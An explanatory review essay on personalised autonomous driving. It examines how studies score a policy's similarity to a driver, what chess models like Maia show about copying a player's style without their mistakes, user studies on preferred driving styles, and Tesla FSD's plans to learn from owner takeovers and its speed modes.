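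The next step is to rescale every indicator for each route, so that the lowest value among the drivers becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If average speeds on one route range from 40 to 60 km/h, a driver who averages 55 gets 0.75. On a faster route with a range of 80 to 110, a driver needs 102.5 to get the same value. This keeps drivers from being rated as fast just because they were on a fast road. But one reckless driver who averaged 80 km/h on the slower route would reduce the 55 km/h driver's value to 0.375 and push the other drivers' values closer together.

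The final score is

1/(1 + MMD),

so identical distributions score 1. The MMD of 0.60 in the gap example would give a score of 0.63. With a single kernel of the kind described above, MMD can't exceed √2, so the lowest possible score is about 0.41. A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that two drivers are 68% alike.

The adaptation method uses the same ten indicators:

1. Train a general driving policy on recordings from another benchmark, Bench2Drive.
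2. Train a small network, the style reward model, to estimate the ten indicators from a trajectory and a map of the surroundings.
3. Adjust the last part of the policy, which plans the path, until its planned trajectories have the same estimated indicators as the driver's real ones.

The style reward model lets training work backwards from an indicator to find how the path should change to correct that indicator. Keeping the rest of the policy unchanged should protect its driving ability.

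### How close is close?

A match score needs reference points. The most important is self-match, which is how closely a driver's trips resemble one another. No copy can reasonably do better than that. The others are how closely the driver resembles another driver and the average driver. If a personalised policy matches its driver no better than an average policy does, it has not captured anything specific to that driver.

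Dong and colleagues report self-match and the match between different drivers, and these put their results in a different light:

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| A driver and the same driver's other trips | 0.941 |
| Two different drivers | 0.681 |
| A driver and the general policy | 0.665 |
| A driver and a policy trained on one of three style groups | 0.61–0.62 |
| A driver and their personalised policy | 0.680 |

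Personalisation moved the policy closer to most drivers (84% of them on one route and 76% on the other), and the improvement is statistically significant. But the personalised policy ended up about as similar to its driver as another person would be. A useful way to express this is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(personalised policy − general policy)/(self-match − general policy).

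Here that is 0.015/0.276, or about 5%.

In a separate comparison of methods, Dong and colleagues report a score of 0.7055 for their own method, 0.6811 for behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the driver's actions directly, and 0.6591 for inverse reinforcement learning. It isn't clear why their method scored 0.7055 here but 0.6800 in the main results. The lower score would put it about level with behaviour cloning. Even with the higher score, their method achieves only about 15% of the possible improvement.

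The comparison lacks a baseline for the average driver. The general policy can't serve as one because the Bench2Drive recordings don't come from human drivers. A policy trained on all 50 people together would show how much of the gain comes from learning about one person, and how much from learning about humans or these routes in general. The style-group policies are the closest to this, but they scored lower than the general policy, which had no adaptation. That suggests something went wrong in training them, so their low scores are weak evidence against style labels.

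Self-match also has to use the same amount of data as the comparison with the policy. The MMD formula counts each trip's similarity with itself, which raises MMD and lowers the score when there are few trips. If two trips by the same person have an average similarity of 0.6, two sets of eight such trips would score about 0.76, while two sets of a thousand would score about 0.97.

The car also affects how recognisable a person's driving is. Seven people in *DriveDNA* had enough recordings in two vehicle models for a comparison. The network's recognition score was 0.816 within one vehicle and 0.750 across vehicles. The sample is tiny, but a policy that learns from a person's driving in their old car probably can't match them as closely when it drives their new one.

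Outside personalisation, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) shows how much the meaning of a score can depend on its ceiling. The challenge measures how well simulated road users reproduce recorded behaviour. Its organisers calculated that a model with access to the test recordings would score 0.722 overall, rather than 1. The best entry came closer to the ceiling for changes in turning speed, where it scored 0.481 against a ceiling of 0.489, than for collisions, where it scored 0.893 against a ceiling of 1.

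### Training and scoring on the same indicators

Person2Drive's method learns to match the same ten indicators that the score measures. The score is therefore a reasonable check that training worked, but it is unfair to use it to compare the method with behaviour cloning or inverse reinforcement learning, which were trained for other targets. A high score is also poor evidence that the policy drives like the person overall, since a policy could match all ten indicators and still overtake in places where the driver never would.

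The advantage may not be large. One alternative that Dong and colleagues tried also trained on the indicators, but without their style reward model, and it scored only 0.6690. In the main results, their method beat simple fine-tuning on the driver's recordings by just 0.004. A better design would train on some indicators and score on others, or add a driver classifier that played no part in training.

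Dong and colleagues chose the indicators because they differed between drivers. That choice partly explains the wide gap between 0.941 and 0.681, unless the gap also appears for drivers whose data they did not use to choose the indicators.

The human study is independent of the indicators. Fifty people compared the personalised policy with the general one, and 76% preferred the personalised policy on one route and 72% on the other. With 50 people, that is clearly more than chance. But preferring a policy isn't the same as finding it similar to a particular driver, and the personalised policy was also simply better at driving:

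| Test routes | Driving score, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Person2Drive | 58.22 → 70.13 | 98.9% → 98.4% |
| Bench2Drive | 54.91 → 55.69 | 13.27% → 15.45% |

The success rate is near 99% but the driving score is 58, which suggests that "success" on the Person2Drive routes means reaching the destination, with or without infractions.

Personalisation did not visibly harm task performance. But the 12-point gain on the Person2Drive routes probably has little to do with individual style, because the personalised policy had learned from people driving in this setting, while the general policy had learned elsewhere. The gain nearly disappeared on the harder Bench2Drive routes. Judges may have preferred the personalised policy because it drove more competently. Researchers could test this by asking judges to compare it with a policy personalised to somebody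 else.

### StyleDrive and scores that depend on a label

*StyleDrive* measures how closely a policy matches a type of driver instead of a person. It contains nearly 30,000 clips of real driving in the United States and Singapore, each labelled aggressive, normal or conservative. The clips don't include driver identities, so they can't provide self-match. Rules based on speed, acceleration and gaps produced one label for each clip, and a vision-language model produced another. A clip counts as aggressive if either label was aggressive, and as conservative only if both were conservative.

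The benchmark takes the score from NavSim, which multiplies penalties for collisions and leaving the road by a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort. The penalties are the same for everyone, but the rest depends on style. An aggressive policy may accelerate 20% harder than normal before it loses comfort points, and a conservative one 20% less. The shortest acceptable time to collision is 0.8 seconds for aggressive driving, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. For progress, the benchmark compares the distance the policy covers in four seconds with the distance the human covered:

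progress = max(0, 1 − 1.2 × ((policy − human)/tolerance)²).

If the human covered 20 metres, the tolerance is 5 metres. A policy that covers 18 or 22 metres scores 0.81, and one that covers 25 metres scores zero.

Adding style labels raised the total score for three of the four systems tested. The best, DiffusionDrive, went from 79.33 to 84.10, and its average path error fell from 1.17 to 1.00 metres. But it scored 83.90 when the researchers gave it the "conservative" label for every clip, so using the right labels added only 0.2 points of the nearly 5-point gain. The reduction in path error is also hard to interpret, because the label comes partly from the driving that the system has to predict. An "aggressive" label, for example, gives the system some information about how fast the human drove.

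*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the labels mostly reflect speed and scene. In 77.5% of the clips labelled conservative, the car was moving slower than 2 metres per second, so many of these drivers may just have been waiting. The labels accounted for about 1% of the variation in how hard people accelerated or braked.

Their alternative separates the two questions. It first discards trajectories that fail on safety or progress, then measures how much harsher the remaining driving is than the human's in acceleration, braking and jerk. Zero means the same as the human. One blend of styles had a NavSim score of 0.954, slightly above the human's 0.948, but its harshness was 2.66, far from human driving, which a combined score could easily have hidden. The harshness figure averages signed differences, so braking too hard and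 accelerating too gently can cancel out. Most of the "drivers" in the study were other driving policies, and the study treated all the humans as one driver.

### What a sound test would look like

A sound test splits the data by whole trips. Short clips from the same trip share traffic, weather and the driver's mood, so if some are used for training and others for testing, a policy can appear to match the driver's preferences when it has only memorised the conditions of that trip. The test trips should come from different days from the training trips and include routes that are not in the training data.

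Researchers should also divide the drivers, choosing the indicators, kernel width and training settings on one group and testing on another. *DriveDNA* does this, with 212 drivers for training, 45 for tuning, 45 for testing and another 53 for testing adaptation from a few minutes of data. Researchers should calculate margins of error from the differences between drivers, because more clips from the same drivers are not evidence about other drivers.

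The personalised policy then has to drive in closed loop, and researchers should score it against its own driver's test trips and against everyone else's. If it matches the other drivers just as closely, it hasn't learned anything specific to its own driver. Researchers should report these scores alongside self-match and the score of a policy trained on all drivers together. It would also help to run some of the driver's recorded paths through the policy's steering controller, since the controller may add jerks that personalisation can't remove.

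Task performance belongs in a separate column from similarity to the person, with collisions listed on their own. Task scores can still penalise a person's style. Some versions of the driving score multiply the result by 0.7 each time the car is too slow, so an accurate copy of a slow driver would lose points. Reporting arrival time and infractions separately shows whether a policy drives badly or just slowly.

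Finally, the test needs real people. A simulated user has only the preferences someone programmed, so testing with one can't show that the list of indicators left out something important. Each driver could take three rides in random order, one with a policy made for them, one with a policy made for another driver and one with a policy made for the average driver. They would then say which ride was most like their own driving. If 50 drivers were only guessing, there would be about a 1% chance that 25 or more of them picked their own policy. Drivers should also be asked separately which ride they liked best, which may well be a different one.

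## What does chess show about copying a player's style but not the mistakes?

In chess, the goal is to win, the rules are fixed, and programs called engines routinely estimate how much each move helps or hurts a player's chances. The best engines have outplayed every human for two decades. By contrast, nobody can say exactly how much a driver's habit of staying left interferes with the task. Online chess sites also keep every move, and some people have played tens of thousands of games. Researchers can therefore check separately whether a policy plays like a particular person and whether it plays well.

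### From the average player to one player

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) found that limiting how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could look didn't make it play more like a weaker human. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version of Stockfish was best at predicting the next move. They instead trained a neural network, Maia, to predict moves from human games without looking ahead. They made nine versions, for players with ratings from 1100 to 1900. (A rating measures playing strength, and the average on Lichess, the site that supplied the games, was about 1500.) Each version predicted best for players near its own rating.

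McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, then took 400 players and trained a copy of Maia further on each one's own games. They measured how often a model predicted the player's exact move, leaving out the openings that many players know by heart. The personal models were right 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best general Maia for that player, but they needed a huge number of games:

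| Games by the player | Moves predicted by the nearest general Maia | Moves predicted by the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal models can also identify players. Given 100 games by an unknown member of the group, the researchers picked whichever of the 400 models predicted the most moves. That model belonged to the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. When they ignored the first 30 moves (15 by each side), accuracy fell to 55%, so favourite openings help a lot.

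A model can identify a player with only a small advantage in predicting each move. If the right model correctly predicts 55% of 3,000 moves and a wrong one predicts 50%, the right model leads by 150 moves, while luck typically shifts either total by about 27. A model can therefore identify its player almost every time and still mispredict nearly half of that player's moves.

### Twenty games instead of 5,000

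Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, present Maia4All, which needs about 20. Like the shared driving models, it has one network for everybody and describes each player by a list of numbers:

1. The network first learns from "prototype" players, who have long histories and come evenly from eleven levels of strength.
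2. A second network, trained to tell the prototypes apart, finds those most similar to the new player. A weighted average of their lists becomes the new player's starting list.
3. Training then adjusts only that list to predict the new player's moves.

With 20 games, accuracy rose by 1.8 points to 53.2%. The older method gained the same amount from 5,000 games, though with other players and a different starting model. When Tang and colleagues skipped the prototypes and adapted the general model, *Maia-2* (2024), directly, 20 games added only 0.4 points. Evidently, so few games are enough because the method first learns how players differ from one another. The second network could also identify a player among 1,100 with 89% accuracy from 20 games, though it had trained on those same people.

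Earlier the same year, *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) presented such lists for 47,864 chess players and described a way to steer a player's list towards a chosen property.

### A better copy of a weak player plays worse

All these models learn to predict what a person will do, so they learn the person's mistakes too. The personal models of McIlroy-Young and colleagues predicted moves of every quality better than the general ones did, from the best moves to serious blunders. The researchers also identified players from their blunders alone with 98.9% accuracy, about the same as from all their moves. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10%. Learning a player's mistakes helps a coach find the errors that this player makes and others at the same level don't, but it is a defect in a policy that should play in someone's style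 and play well.

How the policy picks its moves also affects how often it blunders. Suppose a player in some position makes a sound move 50% of the time and a blunder 30% of the time. A policy that draws moves at random from these probabilities blunders as often as the player. Always playing the most likely move avoids this blunder, but it repeats any blunder the player makes more than half the time.

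Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that the weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they learned from, because the mistakes of many players average away. Averaging removes fewer mistakes from a model of one person, because that person tends to repeat the same ones. The model of players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, because strong players look ahead and Maia doesn't.

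### Staying close to human play while looking for better moves

Jacob and colleagues therefore let the model look ahead, but make it costly to depart from human play. In a given position, they choose the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ).

τ is the human policy, Q(a) is the expected result after move a, and λ sets the cost of departing from τ. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total, so Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move. Rearranging gives

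π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Residual Q-learning has a similar formula, but it starts from a policy that is good at the task and adds a preference, whereas this method starts from the person and adds the task.

Suppose a player who loves attacking has three moves to choose from. A win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

| Move | Expected result | Human policy | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
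|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.55 | 50% | 54% | 60% | 17% |
| Quiet move | 0.60 | 20% | 23% | 39% | 83% |
| Blunder | 0.20 | 30% | 23% | 1% | 0% |
| Average result | | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

With λ = 0.1, the probability of the blunder falls almost to zero, but the attack is still the most likely move even though the quiet move is slightly better. This is because the attack is only 0.05 worse than the best move, while the blunder is 0.40 worse. With λ = 0.02, even a difference of 0.05 outweighs the player's taste.

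The formula defines a mistake only by how much the move lowers the player's expected result. If a player's favorite gambit and a careless oversight both lower it by 0.2, the formula reduces the probability of both moves by the same factor. Because λ is a weight, it also doesn't limit how much a style may lower the expected result over a whole game.

In the chess experiments, the researchers used a tree search instead of calculating the formula directly. The search starts from Maia's probabilities, tries 50 continuations and evaluates the resulting positions with a network that was also trained on human games. This kind of search approximately solves the same problem with the KL divergence reversed, KL(τ‖π). The solution is then π(a) = λτ(a)/(k − Q(a)), with k chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with λ = 0.1, this gives 51%, 42% and 7%, so the blunder gets played more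 often. Jacob and colleagues didn't find the exact form critical in practice.

They then varied how strongly the search favoured the moves that Maia considered likely. For the version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, the results were:

| Pull towards human play | Human moves predicted | Score against Maia without search |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% |
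| 2 | 54.3% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% |

Lowering the pull as far as 2 made the policy both much stronger and better at predicting human moves, probably because the search adds some of the planning that strong players do and Maia lacks. Prediction also tended to improve more in slower games, where people have more time to think.

For players rated 1100 to 1199, accuracy rose much less, from 51.1% to 51.3% at best, and fell to 47.4% with the weakest pull. Making a copy of a weak player play better soon makes it less accurate, because it stops making mistakes that the player makes.

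### Does one player's style survive the correction?

Each Maia model represents the average player at one level, so these results don't show whether one individual's style would survive. Three papers from 2026 come closer to testing that, with mixed results.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, added search to personal models of 16 leading players of the twentieth century. The share of moves predicted correctly fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. Yet by their measure of style, which compares the overall mix of moves and positions, the distance to the player shrank from 0.141 to 0.101. Two sets of games by the same player were 0.046 apart on average. They warn that search may only have spread the moves out more evenly, which could also reduce the distance. The fall in accuracy probably came from some other fault, such as poor estimates of who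 was winning, because similar search settings changed accuracy by only about a point for Jacob and colleagues.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) models eight elite players with nearly the same formula as in the three-move example. It multiplies the probability of each of the five most likely moves by exp(−2 × loss), where Stockfish measures the loss in pawns. A move that loses a pawn's worth of advantage keeps about 14% of its weight relative to the best of the five. Hanna trained the models only on the players' games against opponents outside the group, had the models play one another, and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight.

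One way of personalising the models brought their choice of openings clearly closer to the real games. Of all 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one matched best. So some individual style remains after the correction, at least in openings, where several choices are about equally good. But the same models came no closer to the real mix of wins, draws and losses. Every model, including the general one, used the correction, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes it prevented or how much style it removed.

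In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tries to separate a player's style from their strength. The current general model, Maia-3, already takes the player's rating into account, and a short list of numbers describes how the individual's play differs from the model's predictions. These lists explain only 12–16% of the variation in players' ratings, so they contain little information about strength. But two players with the same rating can make mistakes in different kinds of position, and their lists may well record those differences. The lists improved predictions most for the weakest players. Carlson attributes this to the wider range of reasonable moves at that level, but characteristic mistakes would produce the same pattern.

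*Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that a player can't show style when only one move is right. A cleaner test would therefore look only at positions where an engine rates several moves about equally. A policy that matches the player's choices in those positions and avoids the player's errors elsewhere would have copied the style without the mistakes.

### What carries over to driving

The formula carries over to driving, with τ as a model of the driver and Q as the task return. Habits that barely reduce the return, such as a favourite lane, would mostly remain, while those that reduce it a lot, such as merging into tiny gaps, would become rare. As with Maia4All, a system could probably learn from many well-recorded drivers how people differ, and then need much less data from a new driver.

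However, driving has no equivalent of Stockfish. Chess players agree that the goal is to win, so they can accept an engine's judgment that a move was bad. In driving, whether a choice is a mistake depends on how the task reward weighs time against danger. A three-second gap is an error if the reward is mostly for speed, while a one-second gap is an error if the reward is mostly for safety.

The formula can make a mistake rare but never impossible, which may not be enough. A 1% chance of a blunder is tolerable in a game, but small chances of a dangerous manoeuvre add up over a car trip, so a car would also need hard limits. Like residual Q-learning, the formula can't introduce an action that the starting policy never takes.

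The biggest difference between chess and driving is whom a mistake harms. A chess player who likes risky attacks loses their own games, but a driver who likes short gaps also endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Those people also need to predict what the car will do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car should follow the conventions that human drivers already use, even if it could work out a different solution by practising against itself. At such a junction, the car should stay close to how drivers in general behave, whatever its owner's habits are.

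## Should a car drive the way its owner drives?

Most of the methods so far treat a person's driving as the target, or judge a policy by how closely it matches that driving. This makes sense only if people want a car that drives as they do. Drivers know when they are about to brake or pull out, but passengers don't, so the same manoeuvre may feel worse to a passenger.

### Fifteen students ride with themselves

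In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption by having people ride in a simulated car that copied their own driving, without telling them that it did. Fifteen students took part, twelve aged 18 to 24. In the first session, each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The route had 14 tasks, such as merging between two cars or turning left at traffic lights. In a later session, the students were passengers while the simulated car did six of those tasks, combined into four tests. They rode through each test in four styles, in random order: aggressive, defensive, their own and another participant's.

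In a pilot study, when their recordings were replayed, some people recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks. One remembered stopping too soon because the brake was stiff. The researchers therefore adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out small sideways wobbles on the motorway. The smoothing didn't change the distances to other cars.

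The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving, and how much they would like that style for everyday use. The researchers measured how defensive a style was by averaging features such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in a turn.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but they tended to think it was their own. On each test, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own driving, yet 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of their favourite style, but only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One student said the car had left more room than they would have, although it was repeating exactly what they had done.

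The evidence for a general preference for caution is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the statistical test treated about 60 choices from only 15 students as independent. Nine of the students preferred a different style from their own on at least one driving test, so the other six gave their own style a top rating on all four. Ignoring ties, someone choosing at random would do that one time in 256. So a sizeable minority did seem to like their own driving.

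The shift towards caution was significant in only two of the four tests, a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn at traffic lights. In another test, several students preferred the defensive car even though they had left more room than it did. The recordings also included any mistakes the students made with unfamiliar pedals, so some may have preferred the defensive car because it drove better.

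Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the same people rated both how much they liked a ride and how similar it was to their own driving, so they may have called a ride similar because they enjoyed it. Either way, drivers are poor judges of whether a copy of their driving is accurate, so a policy trained on a driver's own recordings may be a good copy even if the driver can't pick it out.

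### What people say they want

A survey can reach more people, though they have to imagine the ride. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) describes a Florida Atlantic University survey that asked 352 people 46 questions about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Most people wanted the car to drive like them, but less aggressively. Men reported driving more aggressively than women did, and expected a slightly more aggressive car. The exception was people who trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, who wanted a driving style that didn't differ significantly from the one they reported.

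In both studies, many people wanted a car to drive more cautiously than they did. But the students preferred what they believed was their own style, while most survey respondents wanted a milder style than the one they believed they had. Distrust might explain the difference, since the survey respondents were imagining an unfamiliar machine and the students had just watched one drive. A 2025 experiment by Dandekar and colleagues fits this explanation, because people who had watched a car crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had watched it drive well.

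Results from 2026 show that not everyone prefers caution. Of the five people who evaluated *Drive My Way*, two gave their highest scores to aggressive driving in every scenario. The Person2Drive participants mostly preferred a personalised policy to a general one, but they were not offered a gentler version of the personalised policy.

### Which preference should the car match?

Matching the owner's driving perfectly can be the wrong target, because the owner may prefer to be driven differently. Suppose a driver keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds to the car ahead, says in a questionnaire that they would like 2.0, and after trying several settings is happiest with 1.6. A gap of 1.2 seconds will score best on a test that compares the car with recordings of the driver, even though the driver would prefer 1.6.

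The 1.2 seconds shows what the driver does when in control, including when they are in a hurry, and it includes habits they haven't noticed. The answer of 2.0 may partly reflect the driver they would like to be, or worry about the machine. The 1.6 is the best evidence about comfort because it is a reaction to what the car will actually provide, but it still depends on which settings the driver tried. Basu and colleagues point out that their participants could only choose the best of the few styles on offer, which may not have included the one they wanted.

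Recordings are still a useful starting point. Basu and colleagues suggest learning how the style a person wants differs from the one they demonstrate. A car could start with a slightly longer gap than its owner keeps, then adjust it according to the owner's reactions. But the same correction wouldn't work everywhere, because the students' preference for caution varied from task to task.

A passenger's approval after a ride is much weaker evidence of safety than of comfort. Passengers can tell straight away that a car brakes too sharply, but they can't feel a danger that leads to a crash once in several lifetimes of driving.

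### Tesla's plan to remember takeovers

Takeovers also provide evidence of a driver's preferences, mostly by showing what the driver won't tolerate. Tesla plans to use them to personalise Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while the owner watches the road. In June 2026, chief executive Elon Musk said that future versions would remember where each owner likes to park. He called parking at the destination by far the biggest reason people intervene (Electrek, 2026).

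The plan expanded in July, after an owner complained that FSD kept leaving the fast lane or the carpool lane to join a queue, even though the lane it had left was still moving. Musk replied that the car would start to remember the driver's specific interventions and adapt to each person's preferences, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026).

This complaint may not have been about a personal preference. Hardly anyone wants to leave a moving lane for a queue, so a car that does so is bad at the task. If Tesla stored the correction as one owner's preference, every other owner would have to make the same correction. In November, another owner asked Tesla to stop FSD from avoiding the carpool lane, and Musk said version 15 should fix it, which suggests a change for everyone.

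The carpool lane also shows why a car has to remember the circumstances of a takeover. A parent who steers into that lane with two children aboard is obeying the law, but may be breaking it by doing the same thing there alone the next day. FSD already has an automatic setting that uses the cabin camera to check whether the time, the place and the number of people in the car allow it to use the lane. The car would have to make the same check before repeating what a driver did in an earlier takeover.

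The announcement also raised the worry that cars would learn bad habits. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'lar artık sahibine benzeyecek*, a Turkish report, noted that Musk hadn't said whether the system would filter out weaving and speeding. Yeniçağ's *Otomotivde yapay zekâ kişiselleşiyor* reported that unnamed experts were unsure whether the system would treat it as a preference when a driver took over and broke the rules. The concern is reasonable because a takeover shows that the driver wanted something different, but not why.

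Industry sources told Yeniçağ that they expected Tesla to filter out risky takeovers using a menu where drivers selected their reason for intervening. But the only options were "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other", which don't distinguish a driver who wanted more room from one who wanted to tailgate. The menu also stayed on the screen until the driver answered, and many owners said they pressed "Critical" every time just to get rid of it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Version 15 no longer has the menu.

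Tesla began releasing version 15 to a first group of owners on 21 November 2026, with a wide release planned for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) gives the full release notes, which include only part of what Tesla had announced:

| What the car would learn from its owner | Announced | In the version 15 release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Where to park | June 2026 | Yes, from the owner's parking history |
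| How to drive, from remembered takeovers | July 2026 | Not mentioned |
| How fast to drive | August 2026 | Better speed handling in each driving mode, but no mention of learning from the owner |
| Which speed cameras to ignore | – | Yes, after the owner cancels the slowdown twice |

Version 15 also learns routes for the start and end of a trip, but from the preferences of all Tesla drivers together.

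The speed-camera feature is a small working example of learning from interventions. The car slows down when it detects a camera, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster mode. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there. It does this whether the driver cancelled because the camera monitors a different road or because they don't mind speeding past it. But the change affects only that location, and the owner can find it in a menu and delete it, which would be much harder with a habit stored in a network's weights.

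### What regulators have said about faster modes

Tesla's FSD has five driving modes, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Sloth stays under the speed limit, and the car remembers each driver's chosen mode. Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry.

In October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that Mad Max could exceed speed limits, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it was asking Tesla for more information. It added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws, as Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD and was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and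 23 injuries. These figures cover FSD in general, so they don't show how dangerous Mad Max is.

The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and a growing number of European countries have accepted that approval. Tesla's page about the European version, *Article 39*, says the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". A car that also imitated its owner would fit that description only if the owner drove well or Tesla filtered out the owner's bad driving.

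### What one driver's preference costs other people

Whether a car parks nose-first or in reverse makes little difference to anyone else, but its speed can affect other people. In *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, describes how FSD in Standard mode reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Quebec.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and two cars start braking equally hard from the same point, one at 50 km/h and the other at 78. Where the slower car comes to a stop, the faster one is still travelling at

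√(78² − 50²) ≈ 60 km/h.

Driving at 78 km/h instead of 50 saves the owner about 52 seconds on a two-kilometre road, while pedestrians bear most of the added danger. A car that waits too long at every junction also affects others, but the drivers it holds up usually lose time rather than get hurt.

Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adds the car's effect on its neighbours to the reward. The method scores each step at a junction in two ways. The individual reward covers the car's own progress, speed, collisions and arrival. The social reward is, in slightly simplified form,

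S = w₁ × n × (1 − v/v_max) − w₂ × Σ min(Δvᵢ/5, 1).

Here n is the number of other vehicles near the junction, v is the car's speed, and Δvᵢ is the speed vehicle i has just lost, in metres per second. Only losses above 1 metre per second count. The first term rewards the car for slowing down when others are near, and the second penalises it for making them brake. Koev adds a large penalty if the car causes a nearby vehicle to collide.

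In this example, both weights are 1 and two other vehicles are approaching. If the car enters at 80% of its top speed and makes one of them slow by 3 metres per second, its social reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If it slows to 20% of its top speed and nobody has to brake, the reward is 1.6.

The designer then picks an angle α, which sets the balance between the two rewards:

cos(α) × individual reward + sin(α) × social reward.

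An angle sets how a score weighs the car's own progress against its effect on others. At 0° only the car's progress counts, at 90° only its effect on others does, and at 45° they count equally. The system learns a reward from recordings of both selfish and considerate driving, with a penalty for departing from this score. This is meant to let the system learn how to drive from all the recordings while the designer decides how considerate the car should be.

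At a simulated junction, the target made a large difference:

| Target | Collisions | Arrivals | Collisions per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 29% | 55% | 0.53 |
| Prosocial | 23% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Altruistic | 11% | 1% | 11 |

Koev argues that a regulator would have clear grounds to demand the prosocial version, which lowers collisions by six percentage points. But it also lowers arrivals by nine points, so it has almost as many collisions per completed trip, as the last column shows. The altruistic car hardly ever arrives, probably because the formula keeps rewarding it for standing still near other vehicles. All three collision rates are far too high for a real car, and the demonstrators were artificial. The experiment shows that a designer can make a car more or less considerate, but not how many crashes that would prevent on real roads.

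The social reward also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. Koev notes that a car that gives way to every other vehicle may get in the way of a pedestrian waiting to cross. Because the combined score is a weighted sum with no hard limit, enough progress for the owner can outweigh forcing other people to brake.

### Who should set the limits?

Lambert makes a good case for the owner. Until October 2025, FSD owners could choose how far above the speed limit the car would go. Lambert used to allow 15 km/h over, which would have kept the car to about 65 km/h on that road. Version 14 replaced this setting with the fixed modes. Lambert argues that the right speed depends on the road, the conditions, local policing and the driver's tolerance for risk, which a preset mode can't account for. Lambert also had to pay the fine. If the law holds the driver fully responsible for the car's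 speed, the driver should be able to set it.

In this case the owner would have chosen a safer speed than Tesla did, though still an illegal one. In the braking example, a car braking from 65 km/h would still be travelling at about 42 km/h at the point where the car braking from 50 km/h had stopped. Another owner might choose 80 km/h, and the pedestrian would have no say in that choice.

Tesla takes the opposite view. In August 2026, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, called the old control "an anti pattern" and said the company was working to learn users' implied preferences instead. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* (2026) describes the reaction, including one owner's reply that Tesla should then accept liability for speeding tickets.

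The best argument for letting the maker decide is that a safe speed changes with traffic, weather and visibility, so no number chosen in advance will always be right. The maker can also measure risks that no owner would notice. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Tesla counted one major collision for every 6.0 million miles driven with FSD. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 500 years to cover that distance, so they can learn very little from years of pleasant rides about whether one mode is more dangerous than another.

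However, a maker also wants to sell cars. Koev warns that a manufacturer could market selfish driving as a sport mode and leave other road users with the risk. Tesla's modes change from update to update, so owners can't be sure what they have chosen. Some found Standard mode too fast, while one car in Mad Max mode drove at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone. Version 15 checks the driver's attention less strictly in the faster modes, where a distracted driver has less time to react. Nobody outside Tesla has audited its collision figures, so the public has to trust the company's account of the risks.

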